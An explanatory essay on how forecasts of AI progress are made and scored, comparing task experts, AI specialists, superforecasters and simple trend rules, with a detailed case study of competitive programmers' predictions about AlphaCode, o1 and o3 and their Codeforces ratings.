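# Who forecasts AI progress well: competitive programmers, other experts and superforecasters

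## How forecasts of AI progress are made and scored

Forecasting AI progress means predicting what AI systems will be able to do and by when. The people who build these systems make forecasts, as do people whose own skills the systems are beginning to match. Their forecasts can differ by decades. Some can now be compared with what happened to see who did well.

In February 2022, DeepMind's *Competitive programming with AlphaCode* introduced an AI system that performed at about the level of the median entrant in competitive programming, where people write programs to solve algorithmic problems in timed contests and the programs are checked against hidden tests. It was hard to know whose forecast of how good such systems would be in early 2025 deserved the most weight, because different forecasters had different relevant knowledge. Mike Mirzayanov, who founded the contest site Codeforces, knew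 the problems well. He wrote that he had been sceptical, since even simple contest problems often require a competitor to invent an algorithm before writing it, and that AlphaCode had exceeded his expectations. A machine-learning researcher who had never entered a contest knew how fast the models were improving. Someone with a good record of forecasting elections and wars might know neither the problems nor the pace of improvement, but had practice at putting numbers on uncertain events.

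### Four kinds of forecaster

A *task expert* is highly skilled at something AI systems are learning to do. Examples include Petr Mitrichev, a world-class competitive programmer, and research mathematicians. An *AI expert* studies or builds AI systems, or works on AI policy.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock gave the name *superforecasters* to the most accurate volunteers on his team in a forecasting tournament of mostly geopolitical questions, funded by a branch of the US intelligence community. They were the top two percent of forecasters, according to a review of his book on the blog Slate Star Codex. The label is based on past accuracy and doesn't imply any knowledge of AI.

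A *trend forecaster* projects measured trends forward, such as benchmark scores, the length of task that an AI system can finish alone, and training compute, the total computation that goes into developing a model. According to the RAND review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), training compute has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Language models drafted most of the review, and people then checked it.

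These groups overlap. A former programming contest champion who now trains language models is both a task expert and an AI expert, and if she also extrapolates trends in computing power, she is a trend forecaster too. So when one group outscores another, it can be hard to tell which of its members' traits explain the difference.

The word "expert" also means different things in different studies. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) compares "specialists" with superforecasters in a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. The specialists came from fields as far apart as nuclear war and AI. In Tetlock's older studies, the experts were political scientists, economists, journalists and intelligence analysts. None of these studies chose people for their skill at a task that a machine was about to learn.

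### What people forecast, and how a question gets settled

Forecasts about benchmarks are the easiest to check. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score AI systems, and forecasters predict what the best score will be on a given date. The organisers of the 2022 tournament asked for such predictions on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects.

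A milestone forecast is about an event. For example, the same organisers asked in what year an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A milestone forecast that is nearly right still counts as wrong, whereas a benchmark forecast can be off by a few points and still be useful.

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches some stated general capability. A person might give a 10% chance that it happens before 2030 and a 50% chance that it happens before 2047, with the remaining probability on later dates or never. People usually quote the year by which the probability reaches 50%.

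Timelines depend heavily on how the target is worded. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of this 69-year gap may reflect a real distinction, since full automation also requires businesses to adopt the technology. Sarma and colleagues add that a computer scientist who expects artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at human level) by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

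*Resolution* means settling a question by a stated rule once the outcome is known. Suppose a competitive programmer had said in 2022 that AI would not reach the top of the sport "any time soon". If a system got there in three years, the programmer could say that three years is not soon and a critic could disagree, with no rule to settle the matter. The forecast also could not be scored, because it gives no probability. A forecast that could be resolved and scored would give the probability that, by 31 December 2024, an AI system places in the top 1% of entrants in a Codeforces contest held after its training ended.

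Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, describe a "clairvoyance test" for question wording. A clairvoyant who can see the future should be able to answer the question without asking what its author meant. A seemingly clear question such as "Will an AI system beat the median Codeforces competitor?" can fail this test because the answer may depend on how time penalties are treated. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) estimates that 54.3% of entrants did better than the system on average over ten contests, so the question would resolve no. Under the most favourable assumption about time penalties, the figure is 48.4%, and the question would resolve yes.

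Questions about AGI are even harder to settle, and organisers sometimes leave the decision to a person. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, one question in the 2022 tournament depends on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms by 2030 that AGI exists. That question can be settled, but forecasters have to predict Bostrom's judgement as well as AI progress. Forecasting websites tend instead to list concrete feats, and Sarma and colleagues suspect that this makes their forecast dates earlier, because a narrow list is easier to satisfy than the broad idea behind it.

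### Calibration and the two scores

A forecaster is calibrated if events to which she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Gardner and Tetlock (2011) note in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* that weather forecasters are among the best calibrated professionals studied, and attribute this to the forecasters' habit of making explicit predictions and revising them after quick, clear feedback. People who forecast AI rarely get such feedback.

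Calibration alone is a weak test of forecasting skill. If 30 of 100 questions resolve yes, a forecaster who answers 30% to every question is perfectly calibrated but gives no indication of which 30 to expect. A measure of accuracy should also reward forecasters for distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones.

The standard measure comes from meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed it at the US Weather Bureau, where people had argued for half a century about how to grade a forecast. For a yes-or-no question, count the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, take the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, and square it. The Brier score is the average of these squares. Zero is perfect, and a person who always says 50% gets 0.25. (Brier's own version runs from 0 to 2, so some publications report figures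 twice as large.)

Two forecasters, A and B, answer three questions, which resolve yes, yes and no:

| Question | Outcome | A says | A's squared gap | B says | B's squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes (1) | 0.80 | 0.0400 | 0.99 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | yes (1) | 0.60 | 0.1600 | 0.20 | 0.6400 |
| 3 | no (0) | 0.30 | 0.0900 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Brier score | | | **0.097** | | **0.214** |

B forecast questions 1 and 3 much better than A did. But B scored 0.64 on question 2, more than twice A's total for all three questions, so A did better overall. Had question 2 resolved no, B would have won easily, with a score of 0.014 to A's 0.163. Three questions are far too few to rank anybody, which matters for AI because the number of resolved questions is still small.

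The gap is squared so that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule with this property proper. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is 0.7. If she reports 0.7, her expected Brier score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 1.0 worsens it to 0.30, and reporting 0.5 worsens it to 0.25. If the gap were not squared, she would do better by exaggerating, because her expected score would be 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and 0.30 for reporting 1.0.

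The logarithmic score is also proper. It is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. For a yes-or-no question it is never above zero, and closer to zero is better. With natural logarithms, A averages −0.36 and B −0.56, so A still ranks ahead of B. The two scores differ most when a forecaster gives a very low probability to something that happens. If B had said 0.001 on question 2, the Brier penalty would have risen from 0.64 to just under 1, its maximum, while the logarithmic penalty would have risen from 1.6 to 6.9. A forecaster who gives an AI milestone a probability of zero receives an infinite logarithmic penalty if the milestone is reached.

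Published gaps between groups are usually small. *Foresight Arena* (2026) reports that superforecasters scored 0.096 and the general public about 0.121 on ForecastBench, a collection of real-world questions that Karger, Bastani and colleagues built. The square roots of these scores give typical misses of about 31 and 35 percentage points. Comparing such scores across different sets of questions means little, because some sets are harder.

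### Rules that an expert should beat

A good score may only mean that the questions were easy, so a claimed expert's score should be compared with a baseline, usually the score of a forecasting method that requires no insight.

The simplest forecasting method is to use a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before. If a certain kind of breakthrough has come in about one year out of ten, the chance of at least one in the next three years is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Tetlock and colleagues use this compounding formula and note that people tend to underestimate how fast such risks add up. With AI, the harder step is usually deciding which past events are similar enough to count, because there is no long list of earlier cases in which a machine went from median to champion at programming.

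There are two mechanical rules for forecasting quantities. The no-change rule predicts that a number will stay where it is, and trend extrapolation predicts that it will keep changing at its recent rate. According to Sarma and colleagues, the best MMLU score was about 44% in 2020 and over 86% by 2024. In 2024, the no-change rule would have predicted 86% for 2026. A straight line through the two points gives 107%, but the maximum score is 100%. So even with a mechanical rule, the forecaster has to make a choice, here about the shape of the curve as scores approach 100%.

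Trend forecasters can also use a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, the amount of training data and the computing power used to train it. Within the range of the fit, increasing one of these inputs by a given factor lowers the error by a predictable amount. A forecaster who knows how much computing power the next model will use can therefore estimate its error, but can't directly estimate its rank in a programming contest.

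Experts have a poor record against simple forecasting rules. Tetlock collected some 28,000 predictions from about 280 experts on politics and economics, and the average expert did slightly worse than algorithms that predicted more of the same. Gardner and Tetlock also describe the average expert as only a little better than a chimpanzee throwing darts. Tetlock and colleagues complain that people have since made too much of this comparison, because the experts did beat chance but had trouble beating base-rate extrapolation. In a class that Edge (2015) published, Tetlock said that on questions about five years ahead, people who beat chance still do no better than simple extrapolation.

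The 2022 tournament had a similar result. On the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved, individual forecasters did not beat either the no-change rule or trend extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Most benchmark scores do not change slowly, so for AI, trend extrapolation is probably harder to beat than the no-change rule and a better test of forecasters.

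### Why a group beats its typical member

Suppose five people forecast a benchmark score and say 40, 55, 60, 70 and 90, and the actual score is 62. Their forecasts miss by about 13 points on average. The median forecast, 60, misses by only 2, because the guesses that were too high offset those that were too low.

Under the Brier score, the squared gap of a simple mean forecast equals the members' average squared gap minus the variance of their forecasts, so whenever members disagree, the mean scores better than they do on average. On question 2 above, A and B average 0.4, with a squared gap of 0.36. Their own squared gaps average 0.40, and the difference of 0.04 is the variance. Over all three questions, the mean forecast scores 0.134, which is better than the pair's average of 0.155 but worse than A's 0.097. Averaging protects against picking the worse forecaster, but picking the better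 one would have scored better here if anyone could have identified that person in advance.

A median has no such guarantee, but one extreme forecast cannot move it far. In the 2022 tournament, the participants' median was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. The results gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation.

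How much a group gains from combining its forecasts depends on why those forecasts differ. Tetlock and colleagues expect simple averaging to be enough when people have roughly the same information and make random errors in turning it into numbers. If each person knows something the others don't, a simple average leaves some of that knowledge unused, and more sophisticated ways of combining the forecasts should do better.

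Averaging forecasts cannot remove an error that all the forecasters share. In 2019 the foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 questions that had resolved unambiguously by June 2023, but warned that nobody else had thoroughly checked his results. The combined forecast was only narrowly better than chance. It was too low on benchmark scores and too high on growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Between 25 and 100 people answered each question, and within that range, questions with more forecasters did not get more accurate forecasts.

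## Four views on whose forecasts deserve weight

Averaging forecasts cannot remove an error that everyone shares, so it matters whose forecasts are included. Some writers would favor people who have mastered the task, some would favor people with good forecasting records, and some would favor specialists who follow measured trends in AI. Others doubt that any of these groups reliably beats a simple rule.

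### People who have mastered the task

A person who has spent years on a task knows which parts of it are hard, and outsiders often guess wrong. In *LiveCodeBench Pro*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) make this case for competitive programming. They wanted to check reports that language models had overtaken elite human competitors. Their team included medallists from international programming olympiads, who labelled 584 contest problems by the kind of thinking each one takes.

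Some problems mostly require knowing a standard technique. One gives two strings of zeros and ones and asks how few digits of the shorter string must change for it to appear inside the longer one. The strings can be a million digits long, so comparing them position by position is too slow, but a competitor who knows the Fast Fourier Transform can apply it directly. Others depend on an observation. In one, two players take turns painting over pairs of coloured cells, and the program has to work out who wins. The competitor needs to notice that a table of values for small boards eventually repeats every 34 entries, after which the program takes only about twenty lines.

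The models did well on problems with standard solutions, which appear in their training data, and much worse on problems that depend on an observation. Someone who has never competed might well expect a machine to have more trouble with problems that need advanced mathematics.

The medallists also compared 125 failed submissions from OpenAI's o3-mini with 125 from similarly rated human competitors. The model made 34 more errors in the logic of its algorithms and 25 fewer in the logic of the code implementing them. A reader who judges a solution by how clean the code looks would therefore tend to overrate the model.

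Mastery can also help people recognize an inflated result. OpenAI had reported a Codeforces rating of 2719 for its o4-mini model. (Codeforces calculates ratings from contest results, and its top title starts at 3000.) Zheng and colleagues measured a rating of 2116 with one attempt and no tools, and no model they tested solved any of the hardest problems. Extra attempts explained part of the gap, and the researchers conjectured that tools such as a terminal explained most of the rest. They concluded that high performance "appears largely driven by implementation precision and tool augmentation, not superior reasoning." They also found that people perform more evenly than models across types of problem, so a model and a person with the same rating can have very different weaknesses.

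All of this describes what models could do in spring 2025. Using it to forecast means assuming that what is hard for models now will stay hard for a while. Zheng and colleagues left open whether current reasoning methods are inherently limited on observation problems or whether further progress might suddenly make those problems solvable. Mirzayanov's scepticism before AlphaCode came from the same kind of knowledge, and the system still did better than he expected.

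### People with a good forecasting record

In Quillette's *Inside the Superforecasters* (2015), the superforecaster Michael Story said that "an amateur with a good forecasting record will generally outperform an expert without one." He said that nearly all intelligence agencies recruit people for their regional expertise and assume they will also predict well.

His evidence was the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers ran as one of five university-based entries in the US intelligence community's tournament. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes its first two years. More than 2,200 volunteers started, all with at least a bachelor's degree. They gave probabilities for events such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office before 2012, and could revise them until the question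 closed, after 102 days on average. The psychologists randomly assigned the volunteers to conditions such as working alone or in a team, with or without about 45 minutes of training.

After the first year, the psychologists took the five most accurate people from each of twelve experimental conditions. These 60 people became the superforecasters, and in the second year they worked in five teams of twelve. They beat every other group by a wide margin. If they had mostly been lucky in the first year, their scores should have fallen back towards the average. The table gives second-year Brier scores on Brier's original scale from 0 to 2.

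| Group | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

The superforecasters did about as well in a question's first week as untrained individuals did in its last, when much more news was available. Kokotajlo (2019) reports in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* that roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. He adds that people who did well on some geopolitical questions tended to do well on others, as one would expect if forecasting is a general skill.

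It is harder to tell how much of the advantage came from the superforecasters themselves, because they had each other as teammates and knew that the organisers thought highly of them. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) wanted further experiments to test how well superforecasters would have done without the label, and how well ordinary forecasters would have done with it.

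The project's most quoted margins also come from its combined forecasts, not from typical superforecasters. Its best algorithms beat the simple average of a control group by 60%. Tetlock and colleagues attribute a gain of about 35% to better statistical methods, and about 10% each to recruitment, training and teamwork. One of these methods, extremizing, pushes the combined forecast towards 0 or 1. If several people say 70%, each for a different reason, their combined reasons are stronger than any one person's, so the combined forecast should be above 70%. For instance, doubling the log-odds turns odds of 7 to 3 into 49 to 9, or about 84%.

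The best-known argument that forecasting skill beats subject knowledge is that superforecasters outdid professional intelligence analysts by about 30% (almost 30%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*). In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review for the consultancy Arb, Leech and Yagudin (2022) looked for the evidence behind this claim. A newspaper columnist had published the figure in 2013 from leaked results, and people later justified it with an unpublished paper by Seth Goldstein and colleagues.

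Goldstein's team compared the project's most accurate combined forecast with a prediction market inside the intelligence community. In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the group's probability. The analysts' market had an error score of 0.23, while the combined forecast had a score of 0.15, about 35% lower.

Both the people and the method of combining their forecasts differ in this comparison. The project also ran a prediction market for its volunteers, which did about as well as the analysts' market. A plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts. So the method probably explains much of the gap, and nobody knows how the analysts would have done with the better method.

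The study also did not isolate superforecasters. Tim Oliver, a reader of the review, pointed out that the winning method pooled forecasts from a few dozen superforecasters and thousands of ordinary volunteers. A representative of Good Judgment Inc., the company that grew out of the project, confirmed that there was no superforecaster-only group, and Leech and Yagudin corrected their review. Another reader, Christian Ruhl, doubted that the analysts' market measured subject expertise at all. The questions covered a wide range of topics, so a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the rouble.

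Leech and Yagudin were still 99% confident that good forecasters beat the public and 95% confident that they beat simple models. They found surprisingly few studies that compared forecasters with experts. In the best one, forecasters and health professionals performed similarly. Only one unpublished study compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters beat the experts by about 3%. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment Inc. objected that most of the studies in the review did not include superforecasters, and said that the best results come from combining them with experts. His objection is fair, but it means that Story's claim about amateurs and experts had much less direct support than its popularity suggests.

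### Specialists who follow AI's trends

General forecasting skill may not be enough to predict AI progress. Leech and Yagudin thought it might be better to look beyond generalists to "competent ML [machine learning] pros who are excited about forecasting". They argued that people need to understand scaling laws and emerging capabilities to predict them. They were only 40% confident in this suggestion, and would still have chosen the specialists by their forecasting results.

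Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, has made forecasts of this kind. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on computing power and benchmarks, has also made them, and so has the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo later founded.

An AI specialist can start from measured inputs when a generalist has few past cases to go on. If training compute keeps growing four- to sixfold a year, developers will use between 64 and 216 times as much in three years. On a benchmark where each tenfold increase in compute has added a steady number of points, that growth would be worth roughly two such gains. Neither a programming contest champion nor an expert on elections would know this without studying AI.

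Specialists may also know when a trend is about to change. Zheng and colleagues compared two DeepSeek models, one of which reasoned at length before answering. That model's rating on combinatorics problems was nearly 1,400 points higher. A forecaster who knew that developers were working on such methods had reason to expect a jump that earlier scores did not show. But the gain in game theory was among the smallest, so the forecaster would also have needed to know what different kinds of contest problems require.

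The main danger is that specialists will dismiss historical precedent too readily. Superforecasters typically start with the "outside view", such as a base rate, and then adjust for the details of the case. Kokotajlo allows that this may work less well for some questions about advanced AI. But he notes that people often wrongly call a situation unprecedented, and he recommends using the outside view far more than comes naturally.

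### Simple rules instead of people

The evidence against trusting any group of people comes mainly from Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, an Overcoming Bias post on the book, suggests that people might improve political forecasts by "ignoring experts and just doing some curve fitting".

According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, the experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years in their field. For each question, they divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a country's economic growth being below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between. Tetlock collected forecasts and waited for outcomes over almost 20 years. As a baseline, he used an imaginary chimpanzee that gives each outcome a one-in-three chance.

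Overcoming Bias lists the results on a scale where higher is better and the average expert scores zero:

| Forecaster or rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Formal statistical models | 0.070 |
| Cautious extrapolation of each case's own trend | 0.035 |
| Aggressive extrapolation of each case's own trend | 0.025 |
| "Foxes" | 0.015 |
| All experts | 0.000 |
| Equal odds for every outcome | −0.010 |
| "Hedgehogs" | −0.025 |
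| Base rates from the recent past (two versions) | −0.025 and −0.045 |

The formal models, which use past data to predict what comes next, explained 47% of the variation in outcomes on average, while the best people struggled to explain more than 20%. But both simple rules that relied on recent base rates did worse than assigning every outcome equal odds. The results therefore favour extending the trend in each case, and are no general reason to prefer rules to people.

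Tetlock found that an expert's style of thinking mattered more to accuracy than education, experience or access to classified information. Using names borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, he distinguished hedgehogs, who know one big thing and apply it everywhere, from foxes, who know many small things, distrust grand theories and combine evidence that may conflict. In AI, a hedgehog might be certain that more computing power will solve everything, or that language models can never reason.

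Hedgehogs did worse on their own subjects than on other people's, while foxes did better on their own. Foxes also updated their beliefs more when an outcome contradicted their expectations, moving about 59% as far as probability theory required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs. This suggests that subject knowledge can help or hurt, depending on how a person uses it.

Collins reports that the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts beat 95% of individual hedgehogs and was about as accurate as the average of the foxes' forecasts. The hedgehogs' extreme errors were in different directions, so they largely cancelled out.

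Foxes found too many detailed scenarios plausible, a weakness that matters for anyone who forecasts AI by writing scenarios. Tetlock asked some experts whether Canada would break up, then split the possibilities into detailed scenarios involving elections, referendums and recessions. The experts' probabilities for these scenarios should have added up to 1, but they added up to 1.58 on average and to 2.09 among the foxes.

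The book is weaker evidence that well-informed amateurs match experts than people often claim. In a later comment on the Arb review, Leech noted that Tetlock's "dilettantes" were experts with doctorates forecasting outside their own area. Berkeley undergraduates did far worse than the experts.

The economist Bryan Caplan objected that the test was also hard on the experts. The questions were difficult, and the three answer ranges ruled out the absurd guesses an ignorant person might make. The experts also had little reason to try their best. Tetlock and colleagues note that Tetlock had to promise them anonymity and that there was no public competition. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* adds that they worked alone, which is not ideal for forecasting.

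The Good Judgment Project later removed several of these handicaps, and its best forecasters did much better than chance. But in the 2022 tournament, which included questions on AI, individual forecasters again failed to beat trend extrapolation. Simple rules are therefore still a serious alternative to individual forecasters.

### Where the views part

People disagree about whether task experts' skill carries over to forecasting. Olympiad medallists can explain why a model failed on a particular problem, but their forecasts deserve extra weight only if they are also better than other people at judging how soon models will stop failing on such problems.

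It is also unclear whether forecasting skill or knowledge of AI matters more. Story would favour amateurs with good forecasting records, while Leech and Yagudin lean tentatively towards specialists who have learned to forecast. The Good Judgment Project can't settle this, because its questions were about geopolitics. A fair test would give both groups the same AI questions at the same time and combine their answers in the same way, which Goldstein's comparison did not do.

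Knowledge of trends may not help once everyone can see the trend, since anybody can extend a line on a chart. Specialists' forecasts deserve more weight than a mechanical rule's only if the specialists choose better lines to extend or recognise in advance when a line will bend.

The last disagreement is about whether short-run accuracy is evidence of skill at forecasting AI timelines. Most questions in the intelligence tournament covered events less than a year away, and Kokotajlo notes that geopolitical events become much harder to predict beyond about two years. But he thinks the habits of good forecasters look like general ways of finding the truth, which should help with longer-term questions too.

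Some of Tetlock's hedgehogs defended their poor scores by saying they were right about the long-term trends but the questions had closed too soon. Collins replies that they believed in conflicting trends, so only a few of them could have been right. People whose forecasts for general AI differ by decades are in a similar position. Two of them could correctly predict the same benchmark scores for next year and still disagree about whether high scores bring general AI any closer.

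## What competitive programmers predicted and what happened

Competitive programming is a good field for comparing people's predictions about AI at their own task with what happened, because competitors argued about AI in public whenever a stronger system appeared, and AI systems have since taken on the same contest problems as people. Most of the predictions had no probability and some had no date, so nobody can give them Brier scores. Their accuracy still clearly differed, since a few were off by decades and others by months.

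### What a Codeforces rating means

People usually express AI's level in this field as a Codeforces rating. When the site began rating its users, Mike Mirzayanov explained that two people's ratings give the probability that one of them will finish above the other in a contest. He described the system as very close to the Elo ratings of chess players. The notes for the University at Buffalo's *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024), a course on chess data, give Elo's formula. The probability that A finishes above B is

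1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

Suppose A has a rating of 2724 and B has 3000, the threshold for the top title, legendary grandmaster. The gap of 276 points divided by 400 is 0.69, and 10 to the power 0.69 is about 4.9. A's chance of finishing above B is 1/(1 + 4.9), or about 17%. The chance depends only on the gap, so a 200-point lead gives the stronger person a chance of about 76% at any level.

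The same probabilities give each entrant an expected place, which is 1 plus the sum of the other entrants' chances of finishing above her. Against two rivals who each have a 76% chance of beating her, her expected place is 1 + 0.76 + 0.76 = 2.52. Finishing higher than expected raises her rating. The Codeforces user WasylF compared the formula with the results of about 150 rounds and thought it fitted well.

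Problems have ratings too. Zheng and colleagues explain that a person has a 50% chance of solving a problem whose rating equals her own. A system that solves one problem rated 3200 may fail many easier ones, so solving that problem does not give it a rating of 3200.

Most AI ratings are estimates. A company runs its system on past contests, works out where it would have placed, and finds the rating of a person who would typically finish there. The result depends on which contests the company picks, how many attempts it allows, and whether the system's training data included the solutions.

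### AlphaCode and the 20-year comment

In February 2022, a user called Una_Shem posted on Codeforces about AlphaCode, which seemed to perform at a rating of about 1300. Una_Shem asked whether there might soon be a match between AI and tourist, a competitor whom many users treat as the best in the world.

One person, whose reply gained 273 net upvotes, doubted that AI would consistently solve much harder problems "any time soon (in the next ~20 years at least)". They would not have been surprised to see AI solve some hard problems, though, since a problem can be hard just because it takes a lot of code. Another person ruled out AI beating tourist, "at least not in our century", arguing that AI only simulates a mind and can't handle unusual situations. A third expected tourist to stay ahead for about ten years. The last two replies gained no votes.

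A former Go player disagreed, in a reply with 148 net upvotes. They had given up on turning professional after DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo appeared. AlphaCode's programs already used binary search and bit operations correctly, and the player saw "no strong barrier" to it learning to solve harder problems, though inventing new algorithms still looked out of reach. The player also recalled that no strong Go player had given AlphaGo any chance against the champion Lee Sedol, who then lost.

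The people in the thread were often good at working out what AlphaCode could do at the time. One looked at its attempts on problems rated above 2000 and found a program that hard-coded the small cases and did something random for the rest. Another explained that this happened because AlphaCode generated many programs and kept those that passed the sample tests, so on a problem far beyond its ability, it kept only programs that had passed by luck. A third person took seven programs that DeepMind's demonstration site marked as correct and submitted them to Codeforces, which accepted one. Others pointed out that the demonstration site used weaker tests, while the 1300 estimate came from submissions to Codeforces itself, so the rejections did not undermine the estimate.

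The 20-year prediction failed within three years. But the same forecaster predicted that problems which mostly require a lot of code would be easier for AI, and the medallists' work in 2025 confirmed this.

### AlphaCode 2 and Horace He's check

In December 2023, Google DeepMind announced AlphaCode 2 and reported that the system solved 43% of the problems in its test contests and did better than 85% of entrants on average. Some people took this to mean that the system was close to Candidate Master, a title that starts at a rating of 1900.

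Horace He, who knew both machine learning and programming contests and posts on Codeforces as Chilli, checked the claim himself. DeepMind had not entered AlphaCode 2 in live contests, but it had submitted programs to the site from accounts mostly named after animals. Chilli identified the accounts and found that they had been used repeatedly on the same 12 past contests. He picked one run from October 2023 and went through 11 of the contests by hand. For each problem, he noted whether any account had solved it and how many wrong submissions came first. He then added time penalties and looked up the rating of a person with that result. In one contest, three solved problems and 118 penalty points corresponded to a rating of 1104.

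The average rating over the contests was 1630, with 43% of problems solved. A reader suggested using a middle value of 1778 instead. Both figures are well below 1900, but neither clearly contradicts DeepMind's percentile, since OpenAI later placed a rating of 1673 at the 89th percentile.

Chilli also found reasons to doubt that the rating reflected general ability. Eleven of the 12 contests were in Division 2, which is for lower-rated competitors. Codeforces had declared one of them unrated halfway through, so some entrants had probably stopped trying. AlphaCode 2 also gained a lot from speed. In one round it earned a rating of 2196, while others who solved the same problems earned ratings as low as 1640. It solved one problem rated 3200, which DeepMind featured in its announcement, but the next hardest it solved were rated 2200, 2100, 1800 and 1700. No run solved one of the problems rated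 1200. Chilli was somewhat worried that solutions had leaked into the training data, and he wanted a live evaluation.

He called the work solid progress, "although perhaps not enough that I think competitive programming will be solved imminently". That forecast was right if "imminently" meant within a few months, but a year later OpenAI claimed a rating about 1,100 points above his estimate. His check was probably the most careful in any of these discussions, though his forecast gave no date or probability.

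### From o1 to o3

OpenAI's next systems came from training models by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) gives their estimated ratings in simulated Division 1 contests held after the models' training data ended:

| System | Rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (no extended reasoning) | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd |
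| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, with a hand-built selection strategy | 2214 | 98th |
| o3 (early version) | 2724 | 99.8th |

OpenAI built o1-ioi for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), an annual contest for school students. It competed under the same conditions as the human contestants, with ten hours for six problems and at most 50 submissions per problem. For each part of a problem, it generated 10,000 programs, grouped those that gave the same outputs on test inputs, and used a scoring function to decide which to submit. It scored 213 of 600 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. It was in the 98th percentile on Codeforces, but the competition is stronger at the IOI because countries send their best students. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it would have scored 362, just enough for a gold medal.

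Competitors reacted to this generation of models with both calm and worry. In September 2024, Dominater069 estimated that AI performed at a rating of about 1500 in Division 2 contests and 1900 or more in easier ones. "We are mostly fine," he wrote, in a post that gained 545 net upvotes. He did not expect a system to do well on harder problems by generating a huge number of programs and looking for the right one, but he thought an AI that could really reason would be much more dangerous.

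This framing was useful because it named a development to watch for. When OpenAI later ran o3 on the same IOI problems, the model wrote slow but reliable programs to check its faster ones, which it had learned to do in training. OpenAI sampled about 1,000 programs per problem and chose 50 with a simple rule. o3 scored 396, well above the gold threshold of about 360. Some of the strongest systems of 2026 still generate many programs.

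Others expected AI to keep improving. Mirzayanov, who had been sceptical before AlphaCode, restricted the use of AI in Codeforces contests and wrote that there was reason to believe progress would continue. DNR wrote that if AI stopped improving at a rating of around 2000 or somewhat more, it would have to happen "somehow, magically".

OpenAI announced a rating of 2727 for o3 in December 2024, and later published the slightly lower figure in the table. di_z objected that nobody had verified the claim or knew which problems had been solved, and proposed that the model compete in live contests with a screen recording as proof. raoxj asked in *Performance Ratings vs Ratings of Solvable Problems for the Recent GPT Models* (2024) what the rating meant when OpenAI had published so little about its method.

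robinyqc took the claim more or less at face value. If it was right, fewer than 200 active users had a higher rating. He had known that AI would overtake him, but had not expected it to happen in about a year. He recalled finding a post by another competitor, Um_nik, reassuring when AI was at about 1600. Reading it again with 2700 in place of 1600 felt "really strange and unsettling". In the replies, somebody predicted a model at the level of a legendary grandmaster within two years. The same person predicted that everyone except manual workers would lose their jobs within the following ten.

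### Guesses and measurements in 2025

In a Codeforces thread from early 2025, users predicted when AI would surpass the best competitors, such as tourist and jiangly. One person guessed 8 August 2025, another said January 2026, and a third was sure it would happen before 2030 and thought the following year was likely. Someone else said about 2045, arguing that returns diminish and that reaching first place is perhaps a thousand times harder than reaching Candidate Master. Another joked "Before GTA 6", referring to a long-awaited video game.

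In June 2025, Zheng and colleagues published measurements that seemed to favour the later dates. The measurements came from their benchmark, LiveCodeBench Pro, which panels of forecasters later made predictions about. It collects problems from Codeforces, the IOI and the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), a contest for university teams. The researchers capture each problem during the contest, before anybody publishes a solution, so that a model can't just remember the answer. They also use only contests whose organisers have had experts try to get faulty programs past the hidden tests.

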